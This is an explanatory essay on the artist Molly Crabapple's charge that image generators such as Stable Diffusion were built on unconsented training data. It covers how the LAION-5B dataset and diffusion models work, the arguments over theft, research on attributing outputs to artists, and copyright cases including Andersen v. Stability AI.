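# Molly Crabapple on consent, credit and training data in generative AI

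## Molly Crabapple, image generators and the LAION dataset

Molly Crabapple, an artist and writer born in Queens, New York, in 1983, has publicly criticised image generators since 2022. These models make pictures from written prompts, and the ones she names most often are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E. They learn from training data, a very large collection of images with captions. Crabapple says developers took those images from artists without consent, credit or compensation, which she calls theft. Her December 2022 op-ed for the Los Angeles Times, *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It’s starting now*, makes this case and gives a short factual account of where the generators came from. Much of that account can be checked because the German nonprofit LAION published the dataset at its centre, LAION-5B.

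Crabapple started out drawing in nightclubs. After Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest camp in lower Manhattan, she began reporting from places of protest and conflict, including Ukraine, Gaza and the US–Mexico border, producing both the drawings and the text. She calls this work illustrated journalism in an interview for the Berman Archive's *Excavating the Jewish Left*. Vice, Rolling Stone and The New York Times have published it. Her books are the memoir *Drawing Blood* (2015), *Brothers of the Gun* (2018), written with the Syrian journalist Marwan Hisham, and *Here Where We Live Is Our Country* (2026), a history of the socialist Jewish Labor Bund. For the Syrian work, Hisham risked his life to take photographs under ISIS rule, and Crabapple drew from them, according to The World's *Molly Crabapple draws from reality* (2019).

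Illustrators and gallery artists earn their living differently. In an interview with Document Journal (2023), Crabapple compared them to a tailor who hems trousers and the designer Alexander McQueen, who work in the same field but have different economic interests. A gallery artist may sell one piece to a rich collector for a lot of money, while an illustrator makes many drawings, often for very little, and depends on a magazine or publisher to commission each one. An illustrator can therefore lose a commission to a machine-made picture that no collector would want, if it fills the space on the page.

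### What Crabapple found in 2022

According to Hyperallergic's *Can Artists Stop the AI Slop Machine?*, Crabapple noticed pictures online in 2022 that closely resembled her drawings of the Aleppo skyline and her portraits of protesters. She typed her name into DALL-E, DreamStudio and Stable Diffusion, and each returned a clumsy version of her drawing of the ruined city. DreamStudio was Stability AI's website for running Stable Diffusion, so she tested only two models. In Marketplace's *Artists warn of the harm AI-generated illustrations can do to their careers* (2023), she described a prompt for a New York street "drawn by Molly Crabapple", which produced what she called a "crazy robot knockoff" of her style. That prompt mentions no particular work, so it is the clearer example of style imitation, meaning a new picture in an artist's manner. The Aleppo results may have come closer to one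 specific drawing, but Hyperallergic's description is too brief to tell.

Crabapple also reports in the op-ed that she found her art and photographs of her face in LAION's databases. She does not say how she searched, but LAION and a website called Have I Been Trained both offered public search pages.

The two findings are stronger together. A model could produce an inky drawing of a bombed city without any of Crabapple's work in its training data, but it is much harder to see how her name could influence the picture unless the training data included captions containing it. Finding her drawings in the list would not by itself show that a model had learned anything from them.

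### How LAION built its list

Suppose a magazine puts one of the Aleppo drawings on its website, and an editor labels it "Aleppo skyline, drawing by Molly Crabapple". The label is invented, but *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that follow.

The first organisation to visit the page is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scraped the web (collected pages automatically and in bulk) since 2008. About once a month it publishes a snapshot of some 3 billion pages. A site's operator can refuse crawlers through a file called robots.txt, but the artist usually has no say in what it contains. LAION's volunteers searched the snapshots for image tags with alt text, the written description that screen readers read aloud to blind users and that search engines index. The magazine's label is alt text, so the drawing stays in. Without a label it would have been dropped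 at this stage, as most images are. Buschek and Thorp report in *Models All The Way Down* that under 40% of web images have alt text. Sites that add it routinely are heavily represented. Pinterest supplied nearly 155 million of the final image-text pairs and the shop platform Shopify 140 million, so a good deal of LAION-5B is merchandise.

At this point LAION had a web address and a caption for each image. It then downloaded the images to check whether the captions matched them. About 300 cheap cloud machines worked in parallel, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion candidate images would take roughly four to six months, which fits the collection period of September 2021 to January 2022 given in the datasheet for *LAION-5B*.

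Simple rules removed captions under five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes and repeated addresses. The main filter was CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into one list of numbers, u, and a caption into another, v, so that matching pairs point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

LAION discarded English pairs scoring below 0.28 and all others scoring below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the candidates. Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, 16% of the dataset. The editor's wording of the label could therefore determine whether the Aleppo drawing stayed in the dataset.

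The score does not indicate who made a picture or on what terms the magazine published it. LAION did estimate the probability that an image had a watermark, which is one sign of ownership. Beaumont (2022) explains in *LAION-5B*, the announcement of the release, that watermarks are a problem for anyone training a generator. The detector flagged 6.1% of the English-language pairs, or about 140 million. LAION left these images in the list and recorded the watermark probability so that users could filter by it.

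On 31 March 2022 LAION released a dataset of 5.85 billion rows. Each row lists an image's web address, caption, dimensions and scores. LAION did not archive the images, and Beaumont noted that they remained "under their copyright".

### From the list to a model

A developer who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download the images again. LAION supplied a program for this, img2dataset, which visits each address, downloads the picture, resizes it and stores it with its caption. One machine can download 100 million images in 20 hours, and ten machines can download the whole list in a week. The developer then has a copy of the Aleppo drawing, downloaded directly from the magazine's server. If the magazine had already deleted the file, the link would be dead and the developer's copy of the dataset would not include the drawing.

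Few developers train on the whole LAION dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion was trained for 237,000 steps on the English image-text pairs, 194,000 on a high-resolution subset and 905,000 on a subset of images that a model predicted people would find attractive. About two thirds of the steps used this last subset. The technologist Andy Baio, with Simon Willison, examined 12 million images from an even more selective version of that subset. 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion’s AI* reports that almost half came from 100 domains. Pinterest was the largest source, the art site DeviantArt was also among the large ones, and the captions contained many artists' names.

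Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it learns to make pictures by learning to take noise out of them. A separate network first compresses the drawing into a smaller grid of numbers, z. The training program then mixes in random noise, ε:

noisy grid = a·z + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

The drawing is nearly intact when a is close to 1 and almost pure static when a is close to 0. The program picks a noise level at random and gives the network the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption. The network returns an estimate of ε. The program measures the squared error and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that the error would be slightly smaller next time. Then it moves on to other pictures. Training on the Aleppo drawing leaves a tiny change in weights that all the other images have also changed, and the finished model does not store the drawing as a file. However, a model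 can sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which is called memorisation.

The network learns the artist's name from captions. When an image is mostly random noise, the caption is the best clue to the picture underneath. If pictures captioned "Molly Crabapple" share certain habits of line and colour, the network makes smaller errors when it associates the name with those habits, so training strengthens the association. One drawing contributes little, and the network normally needs a number of captioned examples to reproduce a recognisable style.

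To generate a picture, the program starts from pure static and removes the estimated noise step by step. Another piece of the design makes names count for more. In the last stage of training the developers left out 10% of the captions, which taught the network to estimate noise without any text. At generation the program makes both estimates and exaggerates the gap between them:

estimate used = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

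Users commonly set s at around 7. The program multiplies whatever "Molly Crabapple" adds to the estimate, which may partly explain why such imitations look like caricatures.

The imitations may not come from LAION alone. The first version of Stable Diffusion processed prompts with the text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs that it never published. Some of the model's response to an artist's name could come from those pairs, and searching LAION-5B would not reveal it.

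### Checking the op-ed

Crabapple wrote that LAION "sucked up" 5.8 billion images, which matches the 5.85 billion entries in its dataset. "Sucked up" is imprecise, because LAION distributes links, and what she found in its databases was addresses and captions pointing to her work. But LAION did download images, so the usual correction that it only ever dealt in links is also imprecise. It downloaded around 50 billion images to score them, then downloaded the 5.85 billion it kept again to build its search index.

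She is also right that LAION is a nonprofit, though Document Journal later called it a company. Her statement that LAION "handed" the data to for-profit companies suggests a private delivery, when LAION published the list for anyone to take. Its authors recommended research use only, and wrote in the datasheet that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models trained on the uncurated data into production. Yet the same datasheet names Stability AI and the AI company Hugging Face as sponsors, and the paper thanks Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, for money and computing power. Stability helped pay for the dataset and then built its product on it, so Crabapple's picture of the relationship is fair, though her wording is imprecise.

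The reference to "private medical records" comes from a documented case. In September 2022 an artist known as Lapine searched LAION-5B for her own face and found two before-and-after photographs that a doctor had taken in 2013. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* reports that she had authorised them solely for her personal file. The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine believes that somebody then stole the pictures and put them online. The Decoder found many other images of patients in the dataset, and Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their links can lead to medical images. LAION collected Lapine's photographs from the open web, where someone else had already exposed them, and not from a clinic's records. Its collection process was automatic and had no test for privacy.

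Crabapple's claim that a generator "mashes together" existing art is the weakest part of the account. The program uses learned weights to turn random noise into an image and does not cut up stored pictures. Her remark that generators sometimes mimic signatures is more plausible than it may sound, because a network learns a mark that often appears in the corner of pictures as it learns any other feature. When LAION's own team retrained an OpenAI image generator on this data, it produced so many watermarks that the team ran a further round of training to reduce them.

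Crabapple wrote that Stability AI, Lensa, Midjourney and DALL-E all trained on "massive data sets such as LAION-5B". Stability AI certainly did, since the model card on Hugging Face lists the LAION subsets. Lensa was a phone app that ran on Stable Diffusion, so its link to LAION is indirect. Buschek and Thorp state that Midjourney trained partly on LAION-5B and used a subset of 600 million attractive images to refine its results.

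Neither DALL-E nor DALL-E 2, as announced, can have learned from the published LAION-5B list. OpenAI introduced DALL-E in January 2021, more than a year before LAION-5B came out. It announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, six days after LAION-5B's release, which was too soon for even ten machines to have finished downloading the images. Crabapple's phrase "such as" could also cover similar data, and Schuhmann and colleagues assert that most companies scrape the web in the same way for their closed datasets. OpenAI has not published its training data, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The best evidence for it is probably Crabapple's test, in which DALL-E responded to her name.

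The evidence for the image generators in use in December 2026 is mostly of that indirect kind. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse images among its links. Buschek and Thorp point to a larger public list, CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs from the same source, but its existence does not show which companies train on it. There is no known public list of the images used to train the current generators from OpenAI, Google or Midjourney. An artist can still type in a name and look at the results, as Crabapple did in 2022, but cannot look up which drawings the model was trained on.

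## Consent, credit and compensation: the charge of theft

Crabapple's charge of theft rests on three complaints, about consent, credit and compensation. Consent means asking artists before using their work, credit means naming the artists whose work went into the model, and compensation means paying them. The complaints need separate answers because a company could pay artists without asking them, or get their permission without naming them.

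In a Los Angeles Times op-ed in December 2022, Crabapple wrote that developers took images "without the creator's knowledge, compensation or consent". She used almost the same words in a May 2023 open letter, written with the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting and reprinted in ArtDependence's *Restrict AI Illustration from Publishing* (2023). The letter also called the training of image generators "the greatest art heist in history". Neither text mentions credit. Crabapple added that complaint in a 60 Minutes interview in February 2026, covered in CBS News' *AI artist Refik Anadol uses massive datasets and AI*, saying that no artist had given consent or received compensation and that "we don't even see credit".

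### The argument step by step

Crabapple writes polemic and does not number her premises, but the op-ed and the interview together give this argument:

1. Image generators learned from artists' work.
2. Nobody asked, named or paid the artists.
3. The generators could not work without that work.
4. Their output replaces the people it came from.
5. So the taking was theft.

The claim that generators learned from artists' work is hard to dispute, at least for Stable Diffusion, whose developers named the LAION subsets they trained it on.

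The claim that nobody asked is true of LAION's automatic collection, but Crabapple put it more broadly on television: "No artist has been asked for their consent." In a March 2026 reply, *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*, the writer Sean Bonner calls the complaint "demonstrably overstated" and points to the stock-image company Shutterstock's Contributors Fund. By Bonner's account, hundreds of thousands of artists opted in to having their work used as training data and receive payment and continuing royalties. If so, Crabapple's sentence is false, though in context she was talking about popular generators trained on scraped art. Bonner agrees that some artists' work has been used without consent, payment or credit. He doesn't say how Shutterstock asked its contributors. If the company enrolled them by default and let them opt out, that would be a much weaker form of consent.

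Refik Anadol, the artist at the centre of the CBS programme, is Bonner's other example. Anadol says he has used only "ethically sourced" datasets since 2020 and always starts with permission. The Museum of Modern Art commissioned his *Unsupervised* (2022), for which he trained a system on public metadata from the museum's whole collection. A museum can agree to such a project without anyone asking the artists whose work it holds.

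Crabapple's claim that generators "could not function" without artists' work is plausible for art as a whole but much less obvious for any one artist's work. An MIT study published in August 2026 tested the claim for individual artists.

The evidence that AI is replacing artists is mostly testimony. Crabapple told Marketplace that she was in a good position herself, but that her friends faced shrinking budgets and pressure to do more for less. She also said Al Jazeera had used AI to make comics about Middle Eastern history. In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze reports a similar complaint from Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist whose name Stable Diffusion users added to prompts to get better fantasy scenes. Rutkowski and others say interest in their commissioned work has fallen.

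Bonner doubts that imitation does this kind of damage, since the many Banksy knock-offs have not made a real Banksy any cheaper. But collectors pay for a Banksy because Banksy made it, and Crabapple is mainly worried about illustrators, whose editors may not care who made a picture.

Crabapple distinguishes between replacing artists and stealing from them. Photography took a great deal of work from painters, and Marketplace's interviewer asked her how image generators were different. She answered that photographers "didn't break into oil painters' studios" and steal what they found there to make the camera. She also told Document Journal, "Cameras aren't built on paintings".

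This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all new technology is alike, but it makes the charge depend entirely on work being taken without consent. If cameras displaced painters without stealing from them, a generator trained only on willingly given work could displace illustrators without stealing either. Crabapple would probably still object to such a generator, because she told Document Journal that technology under capitalism serves to deskill workers. That objection is about automation and would need its own argument.

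### Can anyone steal a drawing the artist still has?

Bonner's main objection is that theft requires depriving an owner of something. When LAION downloaded one of Crabapple's drawings, she still had the drawing. Bonner quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1813 that a man who lights his candle from another man's does not darken the other man's candle. Bonner also cites the music industry's file-sharing lawsuits of the 2000s. A court ordered Jammie Thomas to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, but the wrong in such cases was copyright infringement, and the record companies still had their recordings.

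Goetze, who defends the charge of theft, agrees with much of this. Goetze calls the open letter's "heist" "obviously false" if taken literally, because nobody removed an artwork from where it belonged. Goetze reads the word as emphasis and looks for a better description of the wrong.

But Bonner's definition is too narrow for some ordinary cases. New York law treats jumping a subway turnstile as theft of services, even though the train runs as before and nobody loses a seat. The passenger has used something without paying the people entitled to charge for it. This does not prove that training is theft, but it means we cannot rule it out just because Crabapple still has her drawings.

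### Goetze's argument from labour

Goetze starts from a digital artist's tweet comparing AI companies to bakers who send robots to harvest other people's wheat. The bakers work to make real bread, but the wheat belonged to the farmers.

Goetze draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke to explain why a drawing belongs to its artist in the same way. Locke held that people own themselves, and therefore own their labour. When they work on something that nobody owns, they mix their labour with it and so own the result. An artist works with ideas, techniques and stories that are free for everyone to use, and owns the resulting picture. On this view, a developer who uses the picture without permission steals the artist's creative labour, and has no more right to the picture than the baker has to the wheat.

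Goetze assumes that somebody can answer Robert Nozick's objection, but does not answer it. Nozick argued that it is unclear what mixing labour with a thing means, and asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has wasted the juice. Goetze's argument is also moral rather than legal, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone does not create copyright.

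A more serious problem for Goetze's argument is that it condemns nearly every artist if using another person's work without permission is always theft. Artists study one another's pictures, copy them for practice and borrow from them, usually without asking. Bonner points out that Cormac McCarthy openly learned from Hemingway and nobody called him a thief. AI companies have likewise told lawmakers that their systems learn as a human would.

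Goetze therefore accepts that lack of consent is not enough by itself, and appeals to the terms on which people share. Artists who post their work expect other artists to learn from it, but they did not expect companies to collect billions of pictures to build a product. Goetze compares this to social media, where people post personal details to keep up with friends without agreeing to personalised advertising.

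This works well for a drawing that Crabapple posted in 2015, but less well for one posted in 2026, when artists have heard of AI training. A company could say that expectations have changed and that anyone who still posts has accepted the new ones. Goetze could answer that people do not agree to a practice merely by learning that they cannot stop it. That seems right to me as a matter of ordinary morality, but the argument then depends on what artists agreed to rather than what they expected.

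Goetze's other answer is that generators differ from human artists in speed and scale. A human artist draws on a limited number of works and produces new ones slowly, while a generator draws on its whole training set and can flood the market. Bonner admits that scale matters, but cannot say whether it changes the kind of act or only its size. Goetze argues that scale makes the result unjust, because income and opportunity move from badly paid artists to large technology companies, and concedes that royalties would not fix this. But a generator trained with every artist's permission would be just as fast, so this argument supports a charge of injustice better than a charge of theft.

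### What a model keeps

The charge of theft would be simpler if a generator contained copies of the drawings it learned from. The technology writer Danny O'Brien argued in *On Stable Diffusion*, a post on Oblomovka, that it cannot contain many: "A 4.2GiB file isn't a heist of every single artwork on the Internet". Willison (2022) quoted the line on 22 December, the day after Crabapple's op-ed, but O'Brien was not replying to her, because he had posted it by 13 December. He also wrote in the post that artists should get paid.

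The arithmetic supports O'Brien. The file holds about 4.5 billion bytes, and Andy Baio puts the number of training images at 2.3 billion. That is just under two bytes per image, or about two letters of text.

A model that averages two bytes per image could still use far more for a few of them. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. An automatic comparison found 94 training images that the model had reproduced almost exactly, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. That is about one in 3,200 of the images they tried, and they had chosen the likeliest candidates. Memorisation is therefore real but rare, and a poster that thousands of websites have copied is at more risk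 than a drawing on one magazine's page.

The finished model's small file size is evidence against the idea that it stores stolen art. It does not resolve Crabapple's complaint about consent, because developers downloaded complete copies of the pictures before training began.

### Taking one artist out

A model can learn from a drawing without being able to reproduce it. The ideal way to measure how much one artist's work influenced a generated picture would be to retrain the model without that work and compare the results. Doing this for every artist would cost far too much.

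Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, got round this by building a generator from separate parts, each a small diffusion model trained on a different selection of the data. The generator averages the parts' estimates. Suppose there are four parts and six artists. Each artist is assigned a different pair of parts, and only those two are trained on the artist's pictures. To remove the artist assigned to parts 1 and 2, the researchers switch those parts off. Parts 3 and 4 were not trained on that artist's work, but between them they were trained on work by all five others. The number of possible assignments grows quickly as parts are added. Twelve parts, with six for each artist, give 924, enough for the 744 artists in one of the study's examples.

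The researchers generated a picture, y, with all the parts switched on. They then generated it again with each artist removed in turn, keeping the starting noise and any prompt the same. They called the largest change the counterfactual radius:

radius of y = the largest distance between y and any yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the picture made without artist i. A small radius means removing any one artist would have changed the picture little. The researchers measured distance both by comparing pixels and by using a model related to the CLIP model that LAION used to compare what the pictures showed.

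Dai and Gifford built 24 of these generators, using between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. In 16 they removed single images, in six they removed all the photographs of one person, and in two they removed all the works of one artist. The radius shrank as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. Training set size accounted for 85% of the variation in the pixel measure and 59% in the content measure, so the trend for content is looser.

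Two of their pictures illustrate the result. One came from a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, and its closest training image was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed all of Campin's work, the picture changed a great deal. The other came from a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, and its closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work hardly changed the picture, so it would have been a mistake to credit him because of the resemblance.

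Dai and Gifford also checked that their unusual design had not produced the effect. They trained 1,282 ordinary models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and found the same decline. It also appeared when they removed a fixed share of the data, when every image received the same number of training passes, and when they used text prompts to generate faces. In another test, with pure black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures stayed exactly the same whichever image the researchers removed.

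The evidence about artists is weaker than the evidence about images in general, because it comes from two generators whose training sets differed in more than size. The largest training set in the study was also thousands of times smaller than those used to train commercial generators. Dai and Gifford reasonably expect the decline to continue at commercial scale, but they did not test it.

The most important gap for Crabapple is that the tests with artists did not use prompts containing names, such as "drawn by Molly Crabapple". Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because a model can learn the same things from many pictures, so others can fill in for any one that is missing. A model could learn what a ruined street looks like from plenty of artists, but it could learn what "Molly Crabapple" means from far fewer pictures. Without them, the prompt would probably produce something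 different, though other people's imitations might fill part of the gap. Dai made a similar point to Yavuz (2026) in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, saying that parodies and glimpses of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might let a model imitate it without the original.

The study weakens the claim that generators needed any particular artist, but not the claim that they needed artists as a group. A baker who takes a handful of wheat from each of ten thousand farms can truthfully tell any one farmer that the loaf would have been the same without that handful. But the baker still took it, and could not say the same to all the farmers together. Dai sees the irony that, for anyone who regards training as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

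None of this affects consent, because the time to ask for it is before training, when there is no output to trace. Credit and payment are harder, at least if they depend on working out whose art produced a given picture.

### Credit and false signatures

In October 2026 Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab reported that ChatGPT was putting real cartoonists' signatures on fake New Yorker cartoons, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026). One of the fake cartoons, which illustrates May's *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (2026), shows Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, with Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER", in the corner.

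With the kind of credit Crabapple wants, readers would learn that Loper's cartoons had helped to train the model. His signature on the picture instead misleads them into thinking he drew it, and makes him answerable for a joke he did not write. Such false attribution can be damaging. Goetze describes how the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, before image generators could imitate her, had to explain to angry readers that trolls had edited racist messages into her comics.

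The signature is still useful evidence. Many cartoonists draw clouds, but few pictures other than Loper's carry his signature, so the model very likely learned it from his work or copies of it. Distinctive details like this might survive attribution decay.

Researchers have tried to make credit possible in other ways. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a method that makes a model unlearn a generated picture, then looks for the training images on which the model's performance has changed most. Dai and Gifford note that researchers usually test such methods by removing large groups of influential images. A method can pass that test and still fail to identify one artist. *ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding an invisible watermark for each artist or style to the training images, and training the model to reproduce the watermarks in its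 output. Developers would have to add them before training, so the method wouldn't help artists whose unmarked work has already been used to train a model.

Instead of crediting artists on each picture, however, a developer could publish a list of the works it used. Goetze finds the demand for sources odd because artists do not normally list their influences, but a company has a record of its training data, while no painter has a record of everything she has seen. LAION, whose dataset Crabapple attacked, did publish such a list, which is how she found her work in it. LAION therefore did better on credit than the companies that keep their training data secret.

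### What payment might come to

Attribution decay rules out paying artists a royalty each time a generated picture draws on their work. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford says the findings raise the question of how to compensate authors when nobody can trace an output to them. Paying artists for the use of their work in training avoids this problem, because a developer only needs to know which works it used.

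The sums could be small. Crabapple wrote in the op-ed that Stability AI was worth $1 billion. Suppose the company had shared that entire amount equally among the 2.3 billion images:

$1,000,000,000 / 2,300,000,000 images ≈ $0.43 per image

An artist with 1,000 images in the training data would receive a single payment of about $435. Even this is generous, because a valuation is what investors think a company is worth, not cash it can hand out. The $101 million that Stability had raised that October, divided the same way, would give the artist about $44.

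Equal shares would also pay as much for a shop's photograph of a kettle as for a drawing that took a week. For an illustrator who has lost regular magazine work, $435 for 1,000 images would not replace much of it. If only artists' work earned a share, and it made up one image in a hundred, the payment would rise a hundredfold. The same $1 billion would then pay about $43 an image, or $43,500 to the artist with 1,000. Crabapple proposes no rate or formula in the op-ed, the open letter or the 60 Minutes interview.

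## Copyright and the courts

Crabapple makes a legal charge as well as a moral one. Image generators "are built on mass copyright violation", she told Marketplace, and she has said that LAION took work she had paid to register with the US Copyright Office. She can make this charge even though she still has her drawings, because copying is enough for infringement. But a court would have to find that someone copied a particular work and that no exception allowed it.

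In the same interview, Crabapple backed a class action by artists against the makers of three generators, saying "I support them with all my heart". She had not joined it, according to PBS News Hour's *Artificial intelligence raises questions about future of art* (2023), and she was not among the seven artists who joined that November. In a class action, a few named people sue for everyone in the same position, so Crabapple could still benefit if the court approves a class that includes her.

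### What registration does

An American artist owns the copyright in a drawing as soon as it is on paper, unless she made it as an employee or signed the rights away. The owner of a US work generally has to register it, for a fee, before she can sue for infringement. If she registered before the infringement began, or within three months of publication, she can also claim statutory damages, which do not depend on proving a loss, and the court can order the other side to pay her lawyers. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

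If Crabapple had registered 100 drawings in time and won, she would have received between $75,000 and $15 million. An artist who had registered too late would have to prove how much the copying cost her or earned the company. An equal share of Stability AI's valuation came to 43 cents an image, so by that measure 100 drawings are worth $43.

In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed Karla Ortiz's and Kelly McKernan's copyright claims in the class action because they had not registered the images they were suing over. He let Sarah Andersen's main claim continue.

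Copyright owners also have only three years to sue, which US courts usually count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have. Crabapple wrote in December 2022 that she had found her work in LAION's databases, so her time to sue over the copying she then knew about may have run out in December 2025. A class action normally pauses this limit for people in the proposed class, but only against the companies it names, and this one does not name OpenAI. Stability AI, the AI company Runway and DeviantArt raised lateness as one of their defences in October 2026 against EVOX, a firm suing over about 104,000 car photographs, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

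### Why a style is not a work

US copyright covers the way an artist expresses something in a particular work, but not ideas or methods, so nobody can own ink splatter or a way of drawing crowds. If copyright covered methods, the first artist to use one could stop all later artists from using it.

The line between an idea and an artist's expression of it is not always clear. In 1976 Saul Steinberg drew a New Yorker cover showing the world as seen from Ninth Avenue, with Manhattan large in front and everything beyond the Hudson tiny. Columbia Pictures later used a similar view, facing east, on the poster for *Moscow on the Hudson*. In 1987 a New York court held that the poster infringed. Anyone could draw a New Yorker's narrow view of the world, but Columbia's artist had also copied how Steinberg drew it, down to details of particular buildings.

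A claim over the picture produced by Crabapple's prompt for a New York street "drawn by Molly Crabapple" would probably fail this test. Unless the picture repeated recognisable parts of one of her street scenes, she could not say which work it copied. EVOX faces the same difficulty, since the three companies argue that their generators' pictures copy only a photographic "look".

The artists in the class action have also brought claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Williams describes their evidence in *AI and Artists' IP*. Midjourney produced ordinary cooks for the prompt "chef", but for "gerald brom chef" it produced hulking demons in a kitchen, much like the fantasy paintings of Gerald Brom, one of the plaintiffs. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had told users that its style feature included "4000 artist names". The artists argue that this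 falsely suggests their endorsement, and that each has a distinctive look that works like a product's packaging. These claims are still pending, but the Act protects a look only if buyers can tell from it whose work they are getting. That may suit a well-known artist such as Crabapple better than the illustrators she worries about most.

### Making the dataset

Crabapple's complaint about LAION concerns copying that took place before anyone generated a picture. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over this kind of copying. LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check whether the image matched its caption. The agency's terms banned automated programs from the site.

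The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It treated the download as copying, even though LAION published only links. But German law has a text and data mining exception for non-commercial research, and the court held that this covered building a dataset and giving it away free. Companies' use of the dataset did not rule out the exception. Neither did Stability AI's funding, because Kneschke had not shown that any company controlled LAION or got its results first.

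The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that a second exception, open even to commercial users, also covered the download, because the agency had not stated its ban in a form that machines could read in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Crabapple would probably lose a similar case against LAION in Germany. Her US registration would not help, since German law protects foreign artists without it. But the Hamburg judges ruled only on LAION's downloading of pictures to check their captions, not on whether Stability AI could download the same pictures again to train a product.

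### Training the model

That question is central to *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the class action Crabapple supports. The artists filed it in California on 13 January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and later added Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion. In his first ruling Orrick called the complaint "defective in many respects". The artists filed a new one more than twice as long, and in August 2024 he let copyright claims against all four companies go ahead. He was deciding only whether the artists would have a case if their account of the facts was right.

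The hearing at which Orrick could rule on the merits without a trial is set for 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he extended the schedule twice in 2026 and does not expect to do so again. No trial date has been set.

The companies' main defence is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors. For one of Crabapple's Aleppo drawings they would look roughly like this:

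- Purpose: the developer copied the drawing to train commercial software, which is a different purpose from showing it to readers.
- Nature of the work: the drawing is creative, and copyright protects creative work more strongly than factual work.
- Amount: the developer copied all of it.
- Market: the generator's pictures may take commissions that would have gone to Crabapple or other illustrators.

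The second and third factors favour the artist but seldom decide a case. The dispute is about purpose and market, and US judges have disagreed about both.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use because it was so different from what the books were for. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. Alsup also held that buying printed books and scanning them was fair use, but that Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million pirated books to keep as a library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each book covered, and only books registered in time qualified.

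Pictures in LAION-5B fall somewhere between Alsup's two categories. Stability AI did not buy them, but most were on open web pages, and a magazine's own website is not a pirate library. Pinterest is harder to classify because its users often post other people's pictures.

Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the schoolchildren comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He wrote that a generator can flood a market in a way that no class of children can, and that this could often defeat a claim of fair use. Meta still won because the authors had presented almost no evidence of such harm. Crabapple's reports of friends with shrinking budgets would not supply that evidence, which would require figures on commissions and prices.

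The US Copyright Office had taken a similar view to Chhabria's in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on training that does not bind judges. It concluded that training would often be transformative, the legal term for copying with a new purpose. But it thought fair use did not cover commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing expressive content, especially if the developer had obtained them illegally. It also accepted that imitations of an artist's style could harm the market for her work even when no single picture infringed. On that view, style matters in deciding whether training is fair use, even though copyright does not protect it.

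On 29 September 2026, an appeals court upheld a finding that the AI company Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from its rival Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The ruling does not bind Orrick, whose court is on the other side of the country.

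In an October brief filed in the litigation against OpenAI, the rights-holders' group Copyright Alliance (2026) relies on a Supreme Court case about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed it for a magazine cover in 2016. In 2023 the Court held that this use had much the same purpose as the photograph, since both were portraits of Prince for magazines. An illustrator could argue that a generated picture likewise has much the same purpose as the drawing it replaces in a magazine. AI companies can reply that Warhol's portrait visibly used Goldsmith's photograph, while most generated pictures copy no particular drawing.

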